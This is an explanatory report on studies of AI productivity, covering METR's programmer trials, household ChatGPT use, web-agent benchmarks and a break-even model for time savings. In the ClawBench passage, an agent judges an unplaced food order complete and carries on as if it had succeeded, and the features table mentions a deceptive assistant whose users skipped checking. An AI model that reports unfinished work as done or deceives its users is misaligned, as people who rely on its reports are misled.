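The researchers labelled what the programmer was doing in 143 hours of recordings, to within about ten seconds. They based their results on the 74 recordings that were complete enough and roughly matched the programmer's notes. When AI was allowed, programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. Instead, they spent some of their time prompting, 4% waiting for the AI and 9% reviewing and cleaning up its output. They were also idle for a somewhat larger share of the time.

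For a job that takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, those shares come to about 5 minutes of waiting and 11 of reviewing. If the model had answered instantly, the job would still have taken about 114 minutes, 14% longer than without AI.

In about 16% of the recorded tasks where programmers could use AI, they sent no prompts. If the whole slowdown came from the tasks with prompts, those took about 23% longer. This figure is rough because programmers often used AI autocomplete, which suggests code as they type, even when they didn't write prompts.

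Much of the time spent on AI produced nothing the programmers could use. They accepted fewer than 44% of the code suggestions from Cursor, so each accepted suggestion has to save enough time to make up for the time spent prompting and checking both it and at least 1.3 rejected ones. One programmer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid all the changes and wrote the code by hand.

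Programmers also had to check and fix the code they accepted. Three-quarters said they read every line the AI wrote, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. These projects had strict rules about style, tests and documentation, so code that worked could still be far from finished. In the UK government trial, people summarising two reports had no such rules to meet and could hand in the summary once it read well.

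### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Before starting a task, programmers rated from 1 to 5 how much experience they had with that type of work, and from 1 to 3 how much of it they could do without looking things up. AI slowed them down more on tasks where they had more experience and needed to look up less. Becker and colleagues call this evidence moderate because they collected these ratings only for the second half of the tasks and the groups were small.

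The programmers' own accounts fit this pattern. One was using Git hooks for the first time (small programs that run automatically when someone saves a change) and thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Another learned about a testing function in the project from the AI. But a programmer who maintained a very specialised part of a project said "there is no way agent mode can do better than me".

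Familiarity with the code can make AI less useful in two ways. A programmer who already knows where a bug is needs less time to fix it unaided, and also has information that the AI lacks. One programmer described a line of code that looked unnecessary but had to stay so that the software would keep working with older data. The AI had no access to that information, and explaining every such exception in a prompt takes time. Others said the AI made changes in the wrong place, as a newcomer to the project might.

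*One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes a much larger trial, which covered 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company and found an average productivity gain of 26%. Most of the gain went to junior programmers, while senior programmers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. But the trial measured output rather than the time taken to complete a fixed task, and output can rise simply because people split their work into smaller changes.

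Project size may matter too. Programmers said that AI did worse in large files and sometimes edited unrelated parts of the code. In the trial, people who knew their project very well were also working on large, old projects, so it is hard to separate the effect of familiarity from that of size.

### Other explanations for the slowdown

Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: the programmers' familiarity with the code, the size of the projects, the AI's unreliable output, its lack of unwritten knowledge about the project, and the programmers' expectation that it would save time. That expectation may be why they kept using AI when it didn't save time.

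A common objection to the result is that the programmers lacked practice with the tools. Only 44% of them had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down about as much as the others. Leaving out each person's first eight tasks with AI made little difference either. The one programmer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience did get faster with AI. That could mean the tool takes a long time to learn, but one person is too little evidence to tell.

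Programmers may also have done more work when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code relative to the estimated length of the task, although this could be chance, and longer code isn't necessarily better. If they added useful tests or features that they would otherwise have skipped, AI slowed down the original job by less than 19%. But programmers who said their tasks had grown in this way were slowed down less than the rest, which is the opposite of what we would expect if extra work explained part of the slowdown.

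Some programmers may have accepted a slower method because it was easier, as people in several of the earlier studies seem to have done. One said working with AI felt like less effort, while another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% continued to use Cursor.

The choice of tasks could have made AI look worse. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. If others did the same, the trial left out some of the work they most wanted help with.

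The result might also have been different with other programmers and projects. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* estimates what repeated trials might find if their results varied as much as those of medical and economic trials do. On that assumption, a repeated trial would have a 66% to 79% chance of finding a slowdown, even if AI had not improved. That is much less certain than the original confidence interval suggests, but the estimate depends on how similar programming trials are to those in medicine and economics.

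### Writing a new program

An earlier trial with a weaker model found a large speedup. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes how GitHub's researchers asked 95 programmers to write a simple HTTP server, a program that answers requests for web pages. Those with GitHub Copilot, which GitHub sells, finished about 56% faster. Less experienced programmers gained more.

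GitHub's researchers used a model weaker than GPT-4, whereas METR's programmers had some of the best models of early 2025, so model quality can't explain why GitHub's programmers got faster and METR's got slower. But the work was very different. GitHub's task was to write a server, a new program with no old code to fit into, and it only had to pass automatic tests that the programmers could see. Becker and colleagues point out that basic web servers are also common in AI models' training data.

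The 56% figure is therefore a poor guide to most professional programming, and it is too old to reliably indicate what AI can now do with a new program. But it shows that the METR result never applied to programming in general. Becker and colleagues themselves say their findings are consistent with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

### The second trial

METR began a new trial in August 2025, when more programmers were using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Its 57 participants, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. The table compares the results, published in February 2026 (METR, 2026), with those of the first trial and shows what each result would mean for a task that takes two hours without AI.

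| Trial and group | Programmers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval | Two-hour task with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 143 min |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 98 min |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 115 min |

Neither later result is precise enough to rule out that AI made no difference. But judging by the published intervals, both differ from the first trial's 19% slowdown by more than chance would usually produce. Better tools are the obvious explanation, though the ten who returned may also have been people whom AI had slowed down less in the first trial.

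The new programmers gained less than the returning ones, which is surprising because some of the new ones worked on smaller and newer projects, where AI should have helped more. The intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance. Who took part and which tasks they submitted may also explain it.

METR considers the new data unreliable mainly because some programmers who didn't want to work without AI declined to take part or withheld tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so people had less reason to accept working without AI.

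Some programmers were less likely to finish a task they had submitted if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done that way. If they gave up mainly on the hard ones, the finished tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was. Some also said the quality of their work differed with AI, for example in how many tests they wrote, so the times with and without AI aren't always for equivalent work.

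METR concludes that AI probably sped up these programmers by late 2025, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much. The conclusion rests partly on conversations with the participants, but programmers in the first trial had been wrong about whether AI saved them time. The change in the measured times makes the conclusion more believable than the conversations alone would.

#### Tasks that programmers expected AI to shorten

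If programmers held back the tasks on which AI saves the most time, the tasks they did submit may show a similar pattern. TFD (2026) looked for one in the published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, and found that AI reduced completion time by 6% overall, by 12% on tasks where programmers had expected to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest.

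This is weak support for METR's explanation. TFD tried different cut-offs to find one that gave a large difference, and reports no margins of error. Programmers can't save an hour on a 40-minute task, so the first group also excluded all the short tasks. Its larger speedup may therefore come partly from the length of its tasks rather than from programmers' ability to pick tasks that suit AI.

TFD also roughly estimates how much the missing data might matter. If half of the programmers and tasks were missing, and the missing ones resembled those with the largest speedups in the data, the overall speedup would rise to 20%. But the missing tasks may be unlike anything in the data, like the 20-hour jobs that one programmer held back because AI could do them in two hours. If someone has one such job and nine two-hour tasks that AI shortens by 6%, using AI for everything reduces the total from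 38 hours to about 19, and nearly all of the saving comes from the 20-hour job.

That saving is real only if the person would otherwise have spent 20 hours on the job. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it faster. The more time AI saves, the more it matters whether such tasks count. In METR's engineer example, halving the time for a code change gave a gain of 33% on the old day's work and 50% on the new day's. If AI instead cuts that time from five hours to one, the gains are 67% and 200%. If documents and code changes are equally important, the value of the work then rises by 124%.

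### People who run several agents

AI agents can work on several tasks at once, which makes it hard to say how long each task took. Suppose a programmer has three changes that would each take 30 minutes by hand. Three agents work on them at the same time for 40 minutes, and each agent needs ten minutes of the programmer's attention. Each change takes ten minutes longer from start to finish than it would by hand, but 20 minutes less of the programmer's attention. All three are finished in 40 minutes instead of 90.

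METR asked participants to record their active time, so in this example the right entry is ten minutes per change. This is easy for someone who works on one task at a time, but programmers who switch between agents have to remember many short periods of attention and assign each to the right task. Several participants in the second trial found this difficult. A screen recording helps less than it did in the first trial because it shows only one agent's work while the others continue off screen.

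Running several agents can also slow the tasks that people do without AI. If a programmer does one of these tasks by hand while an agent handles another, each interruption from the agent slows the manual work. The delay counts toward the unaided time and makes AI look more helpful than it is. Studies could avoid this by assigning people, rather than tasks, to work with or without AI, or by comparing how much people finish in a whole day.

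METR analyzed Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff and suggests that running more agents at once may have contributed to the larger time savings. Programmers in the first trial had much less opportunity to save time this way because of the trial's tools and methods.

### Evidence from later in 2026

AI models have improved a great deal since the second trial. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) compares two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 and the newer Fable 5. METR randomly assigned each participant one of the models, and participants had eight hours of active work to make a program for training AI models run faster. People with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, 45% less time.

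Everyone in this pilot had AI, so it can't show how much time either model saves over working without it. But if Opus 4.6 had slowed people down by 19%, as the tools of early 2025 did, people with Fable 5 would still have needed about a third less time than without AI. Fable 5 could have slowed people down on this task only if Opus 4.6 slowed them much more than the early tools did, which is unlikely. However, the task had a clear measure of success, so the gain may be smaller for changes that have to fit the unwritten rules of an old project.

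The design avoids some of the problems of the second trial. Nobody could hold back a task, because METR chose it, and nobody had to work without AI. The design also fixes the hours of active work and measures the result, so those hours don't have to be divided between several tasks. But a single task can't represent all the work programmers do.

Other recent research still finds that the effect depends on the work. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed studies of AI coding tools and found 187 measures related to productivity, of which a typical study used only five. They conclude that AI can help programmers, but the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for every setting. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's use of these tools, notes that some randomised trials in real workplaces found that programmers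 with AI completed more changes, while others found no reliable difference.

Agents can still be a poor match for specialised work. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) compared robotics engineers' work with and without agents on two days at a company. Results with the agent were at least as good on both days for only one task, which involved writing very repetitive code for robot movements the engineers already knew. Familiarity with the work may therefore help when most of what remains is typing, because the engineer can tell the agent exactly what to write and quickly see whether it is right. The researchers consider the engineers' inexperience with agents a major reason for the weaker results elsewhere, and the gap in code quality narrowed by the second day.

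## Household errands online, with a chatbot or an AI agent

The programmers in METR's first trial knew their code so well that the AI could add little. Few people know household errands that well, because they don't compare car insurance or plan a trip to the same city often enough to get quick at it. Blank and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT makes people 76% to 176% more efficient at "productive" tasks on their home computers, a larger gain than most studies find at work. They suggest people's unfamiliarity with the tasks as one reason for the difference. *AI's big productivity boost*, published by SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Blank is a fellow, gives job hunting, travel planning and shopping for laundry detergent as examples of these tasks.

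The researchers didn't time any errands. They inferred the gain from how long households spent on different kinds of website between 2021 and 2024.

### From browsing time to an efficiency gain

They began by predicting who would take up ChatGPT. They used an AI model to list five main activities for each of about 160,000 websites and judge how many of them ChatGPT could help with. A household's score was the share of its 2021 browsing time spent on sites where ChatGPT could help with at least four of the five, like Wikipedia or the job site Indeed. By the end of 2024, 16.3% of households had tried ChatGPT. Households whose score was one standard deviation higher (on a log scale) were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have tried it.

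The researchers then compared browsing in 2022 and 2024 for 42,886 households. Households with a score one standard deviation higher increased their time on leisure sites by about 4% more, but their time on productive sites grew no faster. They also had 2.5 more ChatGPT adopters per hundred households. If those extra adopters account for the whole 4%, adopting ChatGPT multiplies a household's leisure browsing by an estimated 4.5 and its total browsing by 3.5. Time on productive sites, including ChatGPT itself, rises by only 1%.

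Adopters spent as long on errands as before, so this doesn't yet look like a gain in efficiency. But people who spend more time online would normally spend some of the extra time on productive tasks, as co-author Gregor Schubert explains in UCLA Anderson Review's *Household Use of AI Yields Bigger Productivity Gains Than Seen by Business*. To estimate how much, the researchers used rainy weather, which keeps people indoors and browsing. When rain raised total browsing by 10%, leisure browsing rose by about 14% and productive browsing by about 9%.

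The rest is arithmetic on a logarithmic scale, where productive time normally grows 0.678 times as much as leisure time:

1. Leisure time grew by 1.512, so productive time should have grown by 0.678 × 1.512 = 1.025, or 2.8-fold.
2. It actually grew by 0.011, which leaves a gap of 1.014.
3. The model attributes the whole gap to faster errands. Since e^1.014 is about 2.76, the gain is 176%.

The lower figure of 76% applies if ChatGPT also makes leisure browsing more efficient, by half as much as it does errands. That gain would explain part of the shift towards leisure.

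### What the gain means for one errand

Someone who gets 76% to 176% more done per hour needs 43% to 64% less time for each errand. A hotel comparison that takes half an hour would instead take 11 to 17 minutes.

But that conversion treats the published figures as ordinary efficiency gains, while Blank and colleagues' equations define them as "scaled" gains, equal to (1 + δ)^(1 − η). Here δ is the ordinary gain, and η measures how far people respond to quicker errands by doing more of them. If η is zero, people do no extra errands and the two kinds of gain are the same. The researchers' preferred scenario implies an η of about 0.84, so people put most of the gain into extra errands and only a little into spending less time on them.

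Undoing the scaling in that scenario turns the 76% into a 32-fold gain and the 176% into one of about 500-fold. Even the most modest tabulated scenario implies a gain of about 23-fold, which would cut a half-hour errand to less than 80 seconds. That may happen occasionally, but it isn't believable as an average. Either people respond to quicker errands much less than assumed in the model, or the estimated changes in browsing are too large. The 43% to 64% is therefore at best a rough reading of the study.

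The browsing estimates are also very imprecise. Judging by the published test statistics, ChatGPT could have done anything from cutting productive browsing to about a third of its usual level to nearly tripling it. The model predicts a near-tripling if there is no gain in efficiency, so the data barely rule out that possibility. The shift in how households divided their browsing time is better supported, with leisure's share rising by 31 percentage points and the share of productive sites falling by 21.5 points.

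The assumption that earlier browsing affects later browsing only through ChatGPT use may not hold either. A household that spent much of 2021 on school websites might have had a teenager who would have spent 2024 playing games even without a chatbot. Small errors matter a lot because the estimate attributes the whole difference between higher- and lower-scoring households to a few extra adopters. If something else raised leisure browsing by 1% in the higher-scoring households, it would explain about a quarter of the estimated effect. The timing supports the estimate, though. Households with high and low scores showed no difference in trends in the year before ChatGPT's release, and the gap in leisure time opened mainly in 2024, when many more people were using it.

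It's also hard to see how ChatGPT could more than triple the time people spend online. At the end of 2024, it took up 0.4% of all browsing time, and roughly 2.5% in households that had tried it. Those households may have used it more on their phones, which the data don't cover.

#### Which errands got faster

The study can't show which errands sped up or slowed down. The share of time adopters spent on search engines fell by about 18 percentage points, but Google counts as a productive site even when someone is searching for entertainment. The shares for shopping and job-search sites each fell by only about two points, which could be due to chance.

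ChatGPT use seems to coincide with productive browsing. In the half-hours when households used it, they spent 80% of their browsing time on productive sites, compared with 55% for similar households that never used it. But many of the sites that stood out were for schoolwork, such as Quizlet, and shopping sites were less common than usual. Much of any gain may therefore come from homework rather than household shopping.

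Blank and colleagues give the example of a leaking tap. Someone might spend 20 to 30 minutes on plumbing forums and videos, while ChatGPT can give instructions in under two minutes. These times are illustrative, not measured, and they leave out the time needed to check that the advice fits the tap. Even if errands get faster on average, some could still become slower, like the search for an event in New York that took longer by chat than with menus.

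### Agents that do the errand themselves

A chatbot can suggest a hotel, but the person still has to book it. Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse can take on more of the work. OpenAI says Dots can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Each Dots agent has its own cloud computer, as reported in TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), so it can work while its owner does something else. Seo Hyo-bin (2026), a reporter for the Korean news site iNews24, asked Dots to look into a weekend trip to the seaside city of Gangneung. It compared trains and places to stay, then found the booking page. Seo found it convenient to compare everything in one conversation, but didn't time the task.

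In *ClawBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed people and AI agents on 153 everyday tasks on real websites, such as ordering food or applying for a job. They blocked the final request so that no order or application went through. People took a median of 4 minutes 26 seconds. The best of eight AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, took 11 minutes 38 seconds when it succeeded, about 2.6 times as long. It succeeded on only a third of the tasks, including 62% of the shopping tasks but none of the eight job-search tasks.

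The people in this comparison were annotators recording a reference solution, so they knew what to do and had the details ready. Someone doing the errand for the first time would probably take longer.

*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) found that agents could take tens of minutes to do computer tasks that people finish in a few. The model spent most of that time planning its next action and reviewing the last one, and later steps took longer than early ones. *OSExpert* (2026) reports that agents took 5 to 50 times as long as human experts on complex tasks, partly because they kept retrying steps that had failed.

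Real websites add their own obstacles. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) had seven agents book a flight, shop and write a forum post on a website built for the study. All seven completed every kind of task, typically within three minutes, although one took up to ten minutes to book the flight. ClawBench used different tasks and agents, but the contrast with its results fits what Zhang and colleagues found when they examined 26 of Sonnet's failures. Eight involved a barrier against bots, and in five the agent got stuck logging in or signing up.

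In another seven, the agent did nearly everything but stopped before the final click. An agent can also treat an unfinished task as finished. In one run, Sonnet put a McDonald's order in the basket, concluded that both items were correct and went to the checkout, but never placed a valid order. A person who trusted it would discover the failure only when the food didn't arrive.

#### Newer models

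Sonnet 4.6 is no longer among the best models, and *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 300 tasks across computers, phones and the web, many of them in imitation apps for shopping, banking or booking travel. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 68.5% of the tasks, while people completed 77.3% and took 3 minutes 21 seconds on average. But no model completed more than 42% of the iPhone tasks. The imitation apps lack the barriers agents meet on real websites, so someone at home may get worse results.

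Agents often finish errands that are mostly research quickly, but leave the person with something to check. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 77 requests, such as finding a backpack under $75 or a studio flat to rent. Opus 5.5 averaged about seven minutes and met the researchers' strict standard 55% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra averaged five and a half minutes and met it 49% of the time.

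Many of the flaws were small, such as a detail that the cited web page didn't support, but others could be expensive. One user wanted a quick look at the market before buying a cabin in North Carolina to let to holidaymakers. The agent noted that the property had to be legally eligible, but didn't check whether local rules allowed short lets. A user couldn't spot that gap by rereading the agent's figures and would have to think of the question themselves.

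### Elapsed time and attention time

An agent that takes nearly three times as long as a person can still save the person time if they do something else meanwhile. In ClawBench's figures, a typical errand takes 4 minutes 26 seconds by hand and 11 minutes 38 seconds with a successful agent. Suppose the person spends 30 seconds writing the request and 40 seconds checking the result. Those two numbers and the 20-second looks in the table are invented.

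| | Elapsed time | Attention time |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 4:26 | 4:26 |
| Agent succeeds and the person leaves it alone | 12:48 | 1:10 |
| Agent succeeds, but the person looks in for 20 seconds every minute | 12:48 | 4:50 |
| Average with failures, when the person redoes failed errands by hand | 14:00 | 4:07 |

If the person leaves the agent alone and it succeeds, the errand takes more than eight minutes longer but needs over three minutes less of their attention. That is worthwhile for reordering cat food, but not for buying concert tickets that may sell out.

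Checking on the agent every minute removes the gain, even though the agent succeeds. Eleven checks of 20 seconds each take 3 minutes 40 seconds, and the person ends up giving the errand more attention than doing it by hand would have needed. That doesn't count the time lost in returning to whatever else they were doing.

Leaving the agent alone doesn't help much either if it usually fails. At Sonnet's success rate, the person would redo two errands in three and save only 19 seconds of attention on average. At the 68.5% success rate that Opus 5.5 reached on OS-Omni's tasks, the same calculation gives nearly two minutes. A more reliable agent saves time because people have fewer errands to redo and less reason to check on it.

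In *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents*, Dent (2026) says Dots can work "without any supervision or assistance". That is true of some errands, but at these success rates, someone who never checks will sometimes miss an order that didn't go through.

At least on short tasks, people have to step in less than the regular checks in the table suggest. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) includes timings for CowPilot, a browsing agent that lets its user take over at any point. On standard tasks, the agent worked for 93 seconds on average and people intervened for 24 seconds. The 24 seconds include only the time people spent acting, and someone who watches the screen in between is busy for the whole task. That may be why CowPilot's users were neutral on whether it had made them faster.

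CowPilot describes agents' inability to ask for help as a major limitation. If an agent messaged its user when it reached a login page, the user could step in for a few seconds instead of checking every minute for problems. This could let agents finish some of the ClawBench errands that stopped at a login or just before the final click, though a site that blocks all automated browsers might still stop them.

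Companies that use agents at work often accept long waits for the same reason. According to *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), most can wait minutes for a result, and some collect requests and run them overnight. A household could also let an agent compare energy tariffs overnight, since the answer isn't urgent.

On long research errands, an agent may also cut elapsed time. In a test reported in *VeriWeb* (2025), people had 12 minutes for each of a set of demanding web searches and didn't complete any, although the researchers expect that nearly everyone would succeed without a time limit. Browsing agents typically took about ten minutes on such tasks but often got them wrong.

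Agents can also beat people at tasks that require reading a lot of instructions first. In *Realtime-Bench* (2026), which uses timed tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed 52.2% of the web tasks and people completed 7.3%. People reacted much faster between actions and easily beat the agents at games, but they may have needed more time to understand the unfamiliar rules of the web tasks. An insurance claim with pages of conditions is more like those web tasks than ordering a burger is.

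## Which features of a task predict a speedup or a slowdown

On an insurance claim or a burger order alike, AI saves time on average only if the task takes longer without AI than the overhead plus the expected time spent on failures:

t_H > t_P + t_M + t_R + p × t_repair

Here p is the chance that the AI's output isn't good enough, and t_repair is how long it then takes to correct or redo the work. In this formula, t_R covers only the first check.

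### A break-even length for short tasks

The easy tasks in Yu and colleagues' main experiment took 60 seconds alone and 70 with AI, and the overall averages imply 127 and 102 seconds for the difficult ones. A straight line through these two points gives

t_A = 41 seconds + 0.48 × t_H

On this line, using the chatbot adds a fixed 41 seconds and removes 52% of the time the task would take unaided. The rest remains, perhaps because people still have to read the task and think about the answer. The chatbot therefore saves time on tasks that would take more than about 80 seconds unaided (41 ÷ 0.52).

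This is only an illustration, because a straight line fits any two points perfectly. The times also leave out wrong answers, so they include no cost for failures that people missed. If every failure meant doing the task again by hand, the break-even length would be 41/(0.52 − p):

| Chance of failure | Break-even length |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80 seconds |
| 10% | 100 seconds |
| 25% | 2½ minutes |
| 40% | 5½ minutes |
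| 52% or more | None |

In the last row, no task is long enough, because redoing the failures takes at least as much time as the successes save.

People can also ask for another draft instead of doing the work by hand. Patwardhan and colleagues model an expert who does this and takes over only if no draft is good enough. In their data, one round with GPT-5 takes about 113.5 minutes, nearly all of it review, and succeeds 39% of the time. If every draft had the same chance of success, an expert who kept asking until one succeeded would need 113.5/0.39, or 291 minutes on average, compared with 360 for an expert who asks once and does the work by hand if the draft fails, and 404 without AI. But a model may well repeat its mistake, so later drafts are probably less likely to succeed. Another round saves time on average only if its chance of success is above 113.5/404, or 28%.

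#### Tasks that don't fit the line

The line also gives the time a task would have to take without AI to produce the change Yu and colleagues measured. The table lists this time for the ten tasks with a known reliable change.

| Task | Change with AI | Unaided time the line implies |
|---|---|---|
| Colour from mixing six colours | +41 s | 2 s |
| Colour from mixing white and black | +35 s | 13 s |
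| Name one Olympic medallist | +31 s | 21 s |
| Longer trolley problem | +22 s | 37 s |
| Summarise 50 words | −23 s | 123 s |
| Add seven numbers | −31 s | 139 s |
| Summarise 200 words | −37 s | 151 s |
| Five other words for "enjoy" | −57 s | 188 s |
| Rewrite a paragraph | −81 s | 235 s |
| Five-sentence product review | −89 s | 250 s |

Thirteen seconds to name the colour grey and about four minutes to write a five-sentence review are both believable. But nobody can read the question about six colours and answer it in two seconds, and 37 seconds is very short for reading the longer trolley problem and justifying a decision. Two minutes seems too long for a one-sentence summary of 50 words, as does three minutes for five synonyms.

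Chance could explain some of these misfits, because the uncertainty in the measured changes could shift each implied time by about 40 seconds either way. Even with that shift, finding synonyms would have to take nearly two and a half minutes for length alone to explain the result. Something other than length probably makes AI unusually useful for finding words.

### Seven features and their exceptions

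Each feature in the table should make a speedup more likely, because it lengthens the time the task takes without AI or reduces the overhead or the chance of failure. Each also has an exception.

| Feature | Case that fits | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| The task takes long without AI | Summarising two reports took 70% less time | Two-hour changes to familiar code took 19% longer |
| The AI reads or writes a lot in return for a short request | Questions about long videos became faster | Adding seven numbers became faster with almost nothing to read or write |
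| The person doesn't know the answer | Finding five synonyms became faster | Mixing six colours became slower |
| The person has little context to supply | Some doctors saved time on notes that a scribe drafted from the conversation | Mixing white and black became slower |
| Checking is quick | Rewriting a paragraph became faster, and people can compare the two versions line by line | People with a deceptive assistant saved time on long videos because they often didn't check |
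| The AI seldom fails | Copilot's summaries were accurate and fast | The logic problem became slower even for people who got it right |
| The person has little experience | Less experienced programmers gained more when writing a web server | Robotics engineers did best with an agent on code they already knew how to write |

The exceptions arise because each feature affects only part of the formula. The question about white and black needed no context, and GPT-4o surely knew the answer, but people could answer it themselves in less time than any prompt took. Checking an answer about a long video takes minutes, which people save if they don't check.

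### Length and the kind of answer

A trial of Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for people who manage an organisation's accounts and devices, suggests a longer break-even length. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024), Bono and Xu, who both work for Microsoft, asked 181 freelancers questions about a simulated organisation, such as why someone couldn't sign in. About half of the freelancers, chosen at random, had Copilot inside the administration software.

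| Type of question | Number | Minutes each without Copilot | Minutes each with Copilot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 4 | 2.4 | 3.0 | +25% |
| Select all that apply | 4 | 5.0 | 3.8 | −24% |
| Written answer | 3 | 14.6 | 5.7 | −61% |

On a line drawn through the first and last rows, the break-even length is just over three minutes, more than twice as long as for Yu and colleagues' tasks. The middle row falls close to this line. The break-even length is probably longer partly because Copilot responded slowly, which Bono and Xu blame for the slowdown on multiple-choice questions. People also seem to have been learning to use the tool, since they lost most of the time on the first of those questions. Without that question, the slowdown was 11% and could be due to chance.

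Because Copilot users were more accurate, Bono and Xu used a statistical model to compare the groups' times at equal accuracy. The model matters most for the written answers, where people with Copilot scored 1.66 out of 3 and people without it scored 0.67. Few people without Copilot can have reached the higher score, so the 61% depends on the model's assumptions about how much longer they would have needed to reach it.

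The longer questions also required people to go through sign-in records or policy settings and pull out the relevant facts to write an answer, which Copilot could do for them. The multiple-choice questions gave them a short list of possible answers. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of length from the effect of how much reading and writing the AI replaced.

Other studies find time savings on text-heavy work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment in which law students with GPT-4 took 22% less time on average to draft a complaint, a contract, part of an employee handbook and a client memo. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers. Those who used AI reported their largest savings on problem-solving and data analysis (11.8%) and on developing educational materials (9.8%). These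 are the workers' own estimates, and in the UK government trial, such estimates for data analysis were far from the results of a timed test.

AI can also be more likely to fail on longer tasks. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, found in a January 2026 analysis of conversations that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer. Anthropic estimates that the success rate falls to 50% at about 3.5 hours when software sends the requests, and at about 19 hours when people use the chat website. On the website, people can split a long task into steps and correct mistakes. They also tend to bring tasks they expect Claude to handle, so 19 hours is probably too optimistic for a task picked at random. Claude itself judged how long the tasks would take a person and whether it had succeeded.

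### Common problems, rare problems and experience

Customer-support agents don't need AI to suggest a reply to a question they answer every day. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents during the gradual rollout of an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour, or spent 13% less working time per issue. The average conversation became only about 8.5% shorter, because part of the gain came from handling more conversations at once. A customer would therefore notice less of a speedup than the employer.

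*Generative AI at Work* finds the largest gains on moderately rare problems. Customer-support agents have less experience with these, but the AI's training data still includes enough examples for it to help. As problems get rarer, they take longer to solve without AI, but the AI is also more likely to fail. AI often had less to offer the programmers in METR's first trial, because they knew their code very well and it had unwritten rules that the AI had no access to.

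In Suh and Oh's survey, by contrast, handling customer complaints was one of ten tasks, out of 156, on which workers reported losing time with AI. The difference may be due to the tools, because describing a complaint to a general chatbot takes more typing than using an assistant that can follow the conversation. Some of the ten results may also be due to chance, because a task needed only 30 respondents to be included.

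Most research finds that less experienced or less skilled people gain more from AI. *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* (Coupé and Wu, 2025) covers 26 papers that compared such groups. Those with less skill or experience gained most in 16 papers, the result depended on what the researchers measured in six, and the most skilled gained most or everyone gained about equally in four. *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that AI narrowed, but did not close, the gap between people with more and less education.

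The effect of experience on time saved can be small, however. Among the Korean workers who used AI, time savings were only 1.9 percentage points larger for those with 20 years less experience. In the Security Copilot trial, the more experienced people saved more time on device management (30% compared with 13%), although the difference could be due to chance.

Experience affects both how much time AI can save and how much time it takes to use. An expert works faster than a novice without AI, which leaves less time to save, but can also write a more precise request and spot a bad answer sooner. Which effect is larger depends on the work. AI can save an expert from typing repetitive code, but it saves hardly any typing when the expert already knows which line to change.

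### Context and repeated prompts

How much context the person has to supply matters more than how much the task needs. The Security Copilot questions depended on sign-in records, device settings and policies that would have taken a long time to paste into a chatbot, but Copilot already had access to them. Access to files doesn't help when the missing information isn't written down, as some of it wasn't in METR's first trial.

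People who leave something important out of a prompt often have to prompt again. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025), a study of programmers using GitHub Copilot, found that tasks with more chat prompts took longer, and suggests that programmers were spending time refining their prompts. Task difficulty could also explain the result, since difficult tasks take longer and give people more reason to ask for help. Programmers who used only the chat or only the suggestions in their code worked faster than without Copilot, but those who used both on the same task saved no time.

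### Faster work that is wrong

People can't count on noticing when AI has failed. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) revisits the 2023 experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consulting tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On one set of tasks, developing and marketing a new product, consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster and completed 12% more subtasks. Graders rated their work about 32% higher.

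The other task was to recommend a strategy for a company's brands, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. GPT-4 processed the figures correctly but missed a clue in the notes. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got the answer right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4. Consultants who also got a short introduction to writing prompts did worst, at 60%. The introduction may have made them trust GPT-4 more, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

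By Lijo's calculation, GPT-4 saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 49 minutes to fix. That limit would fall to 28 minutes for consultants with the introduction, because they made more errors, if they saved as much time as the others. A wrong brand strategy could easily waste more time than that.

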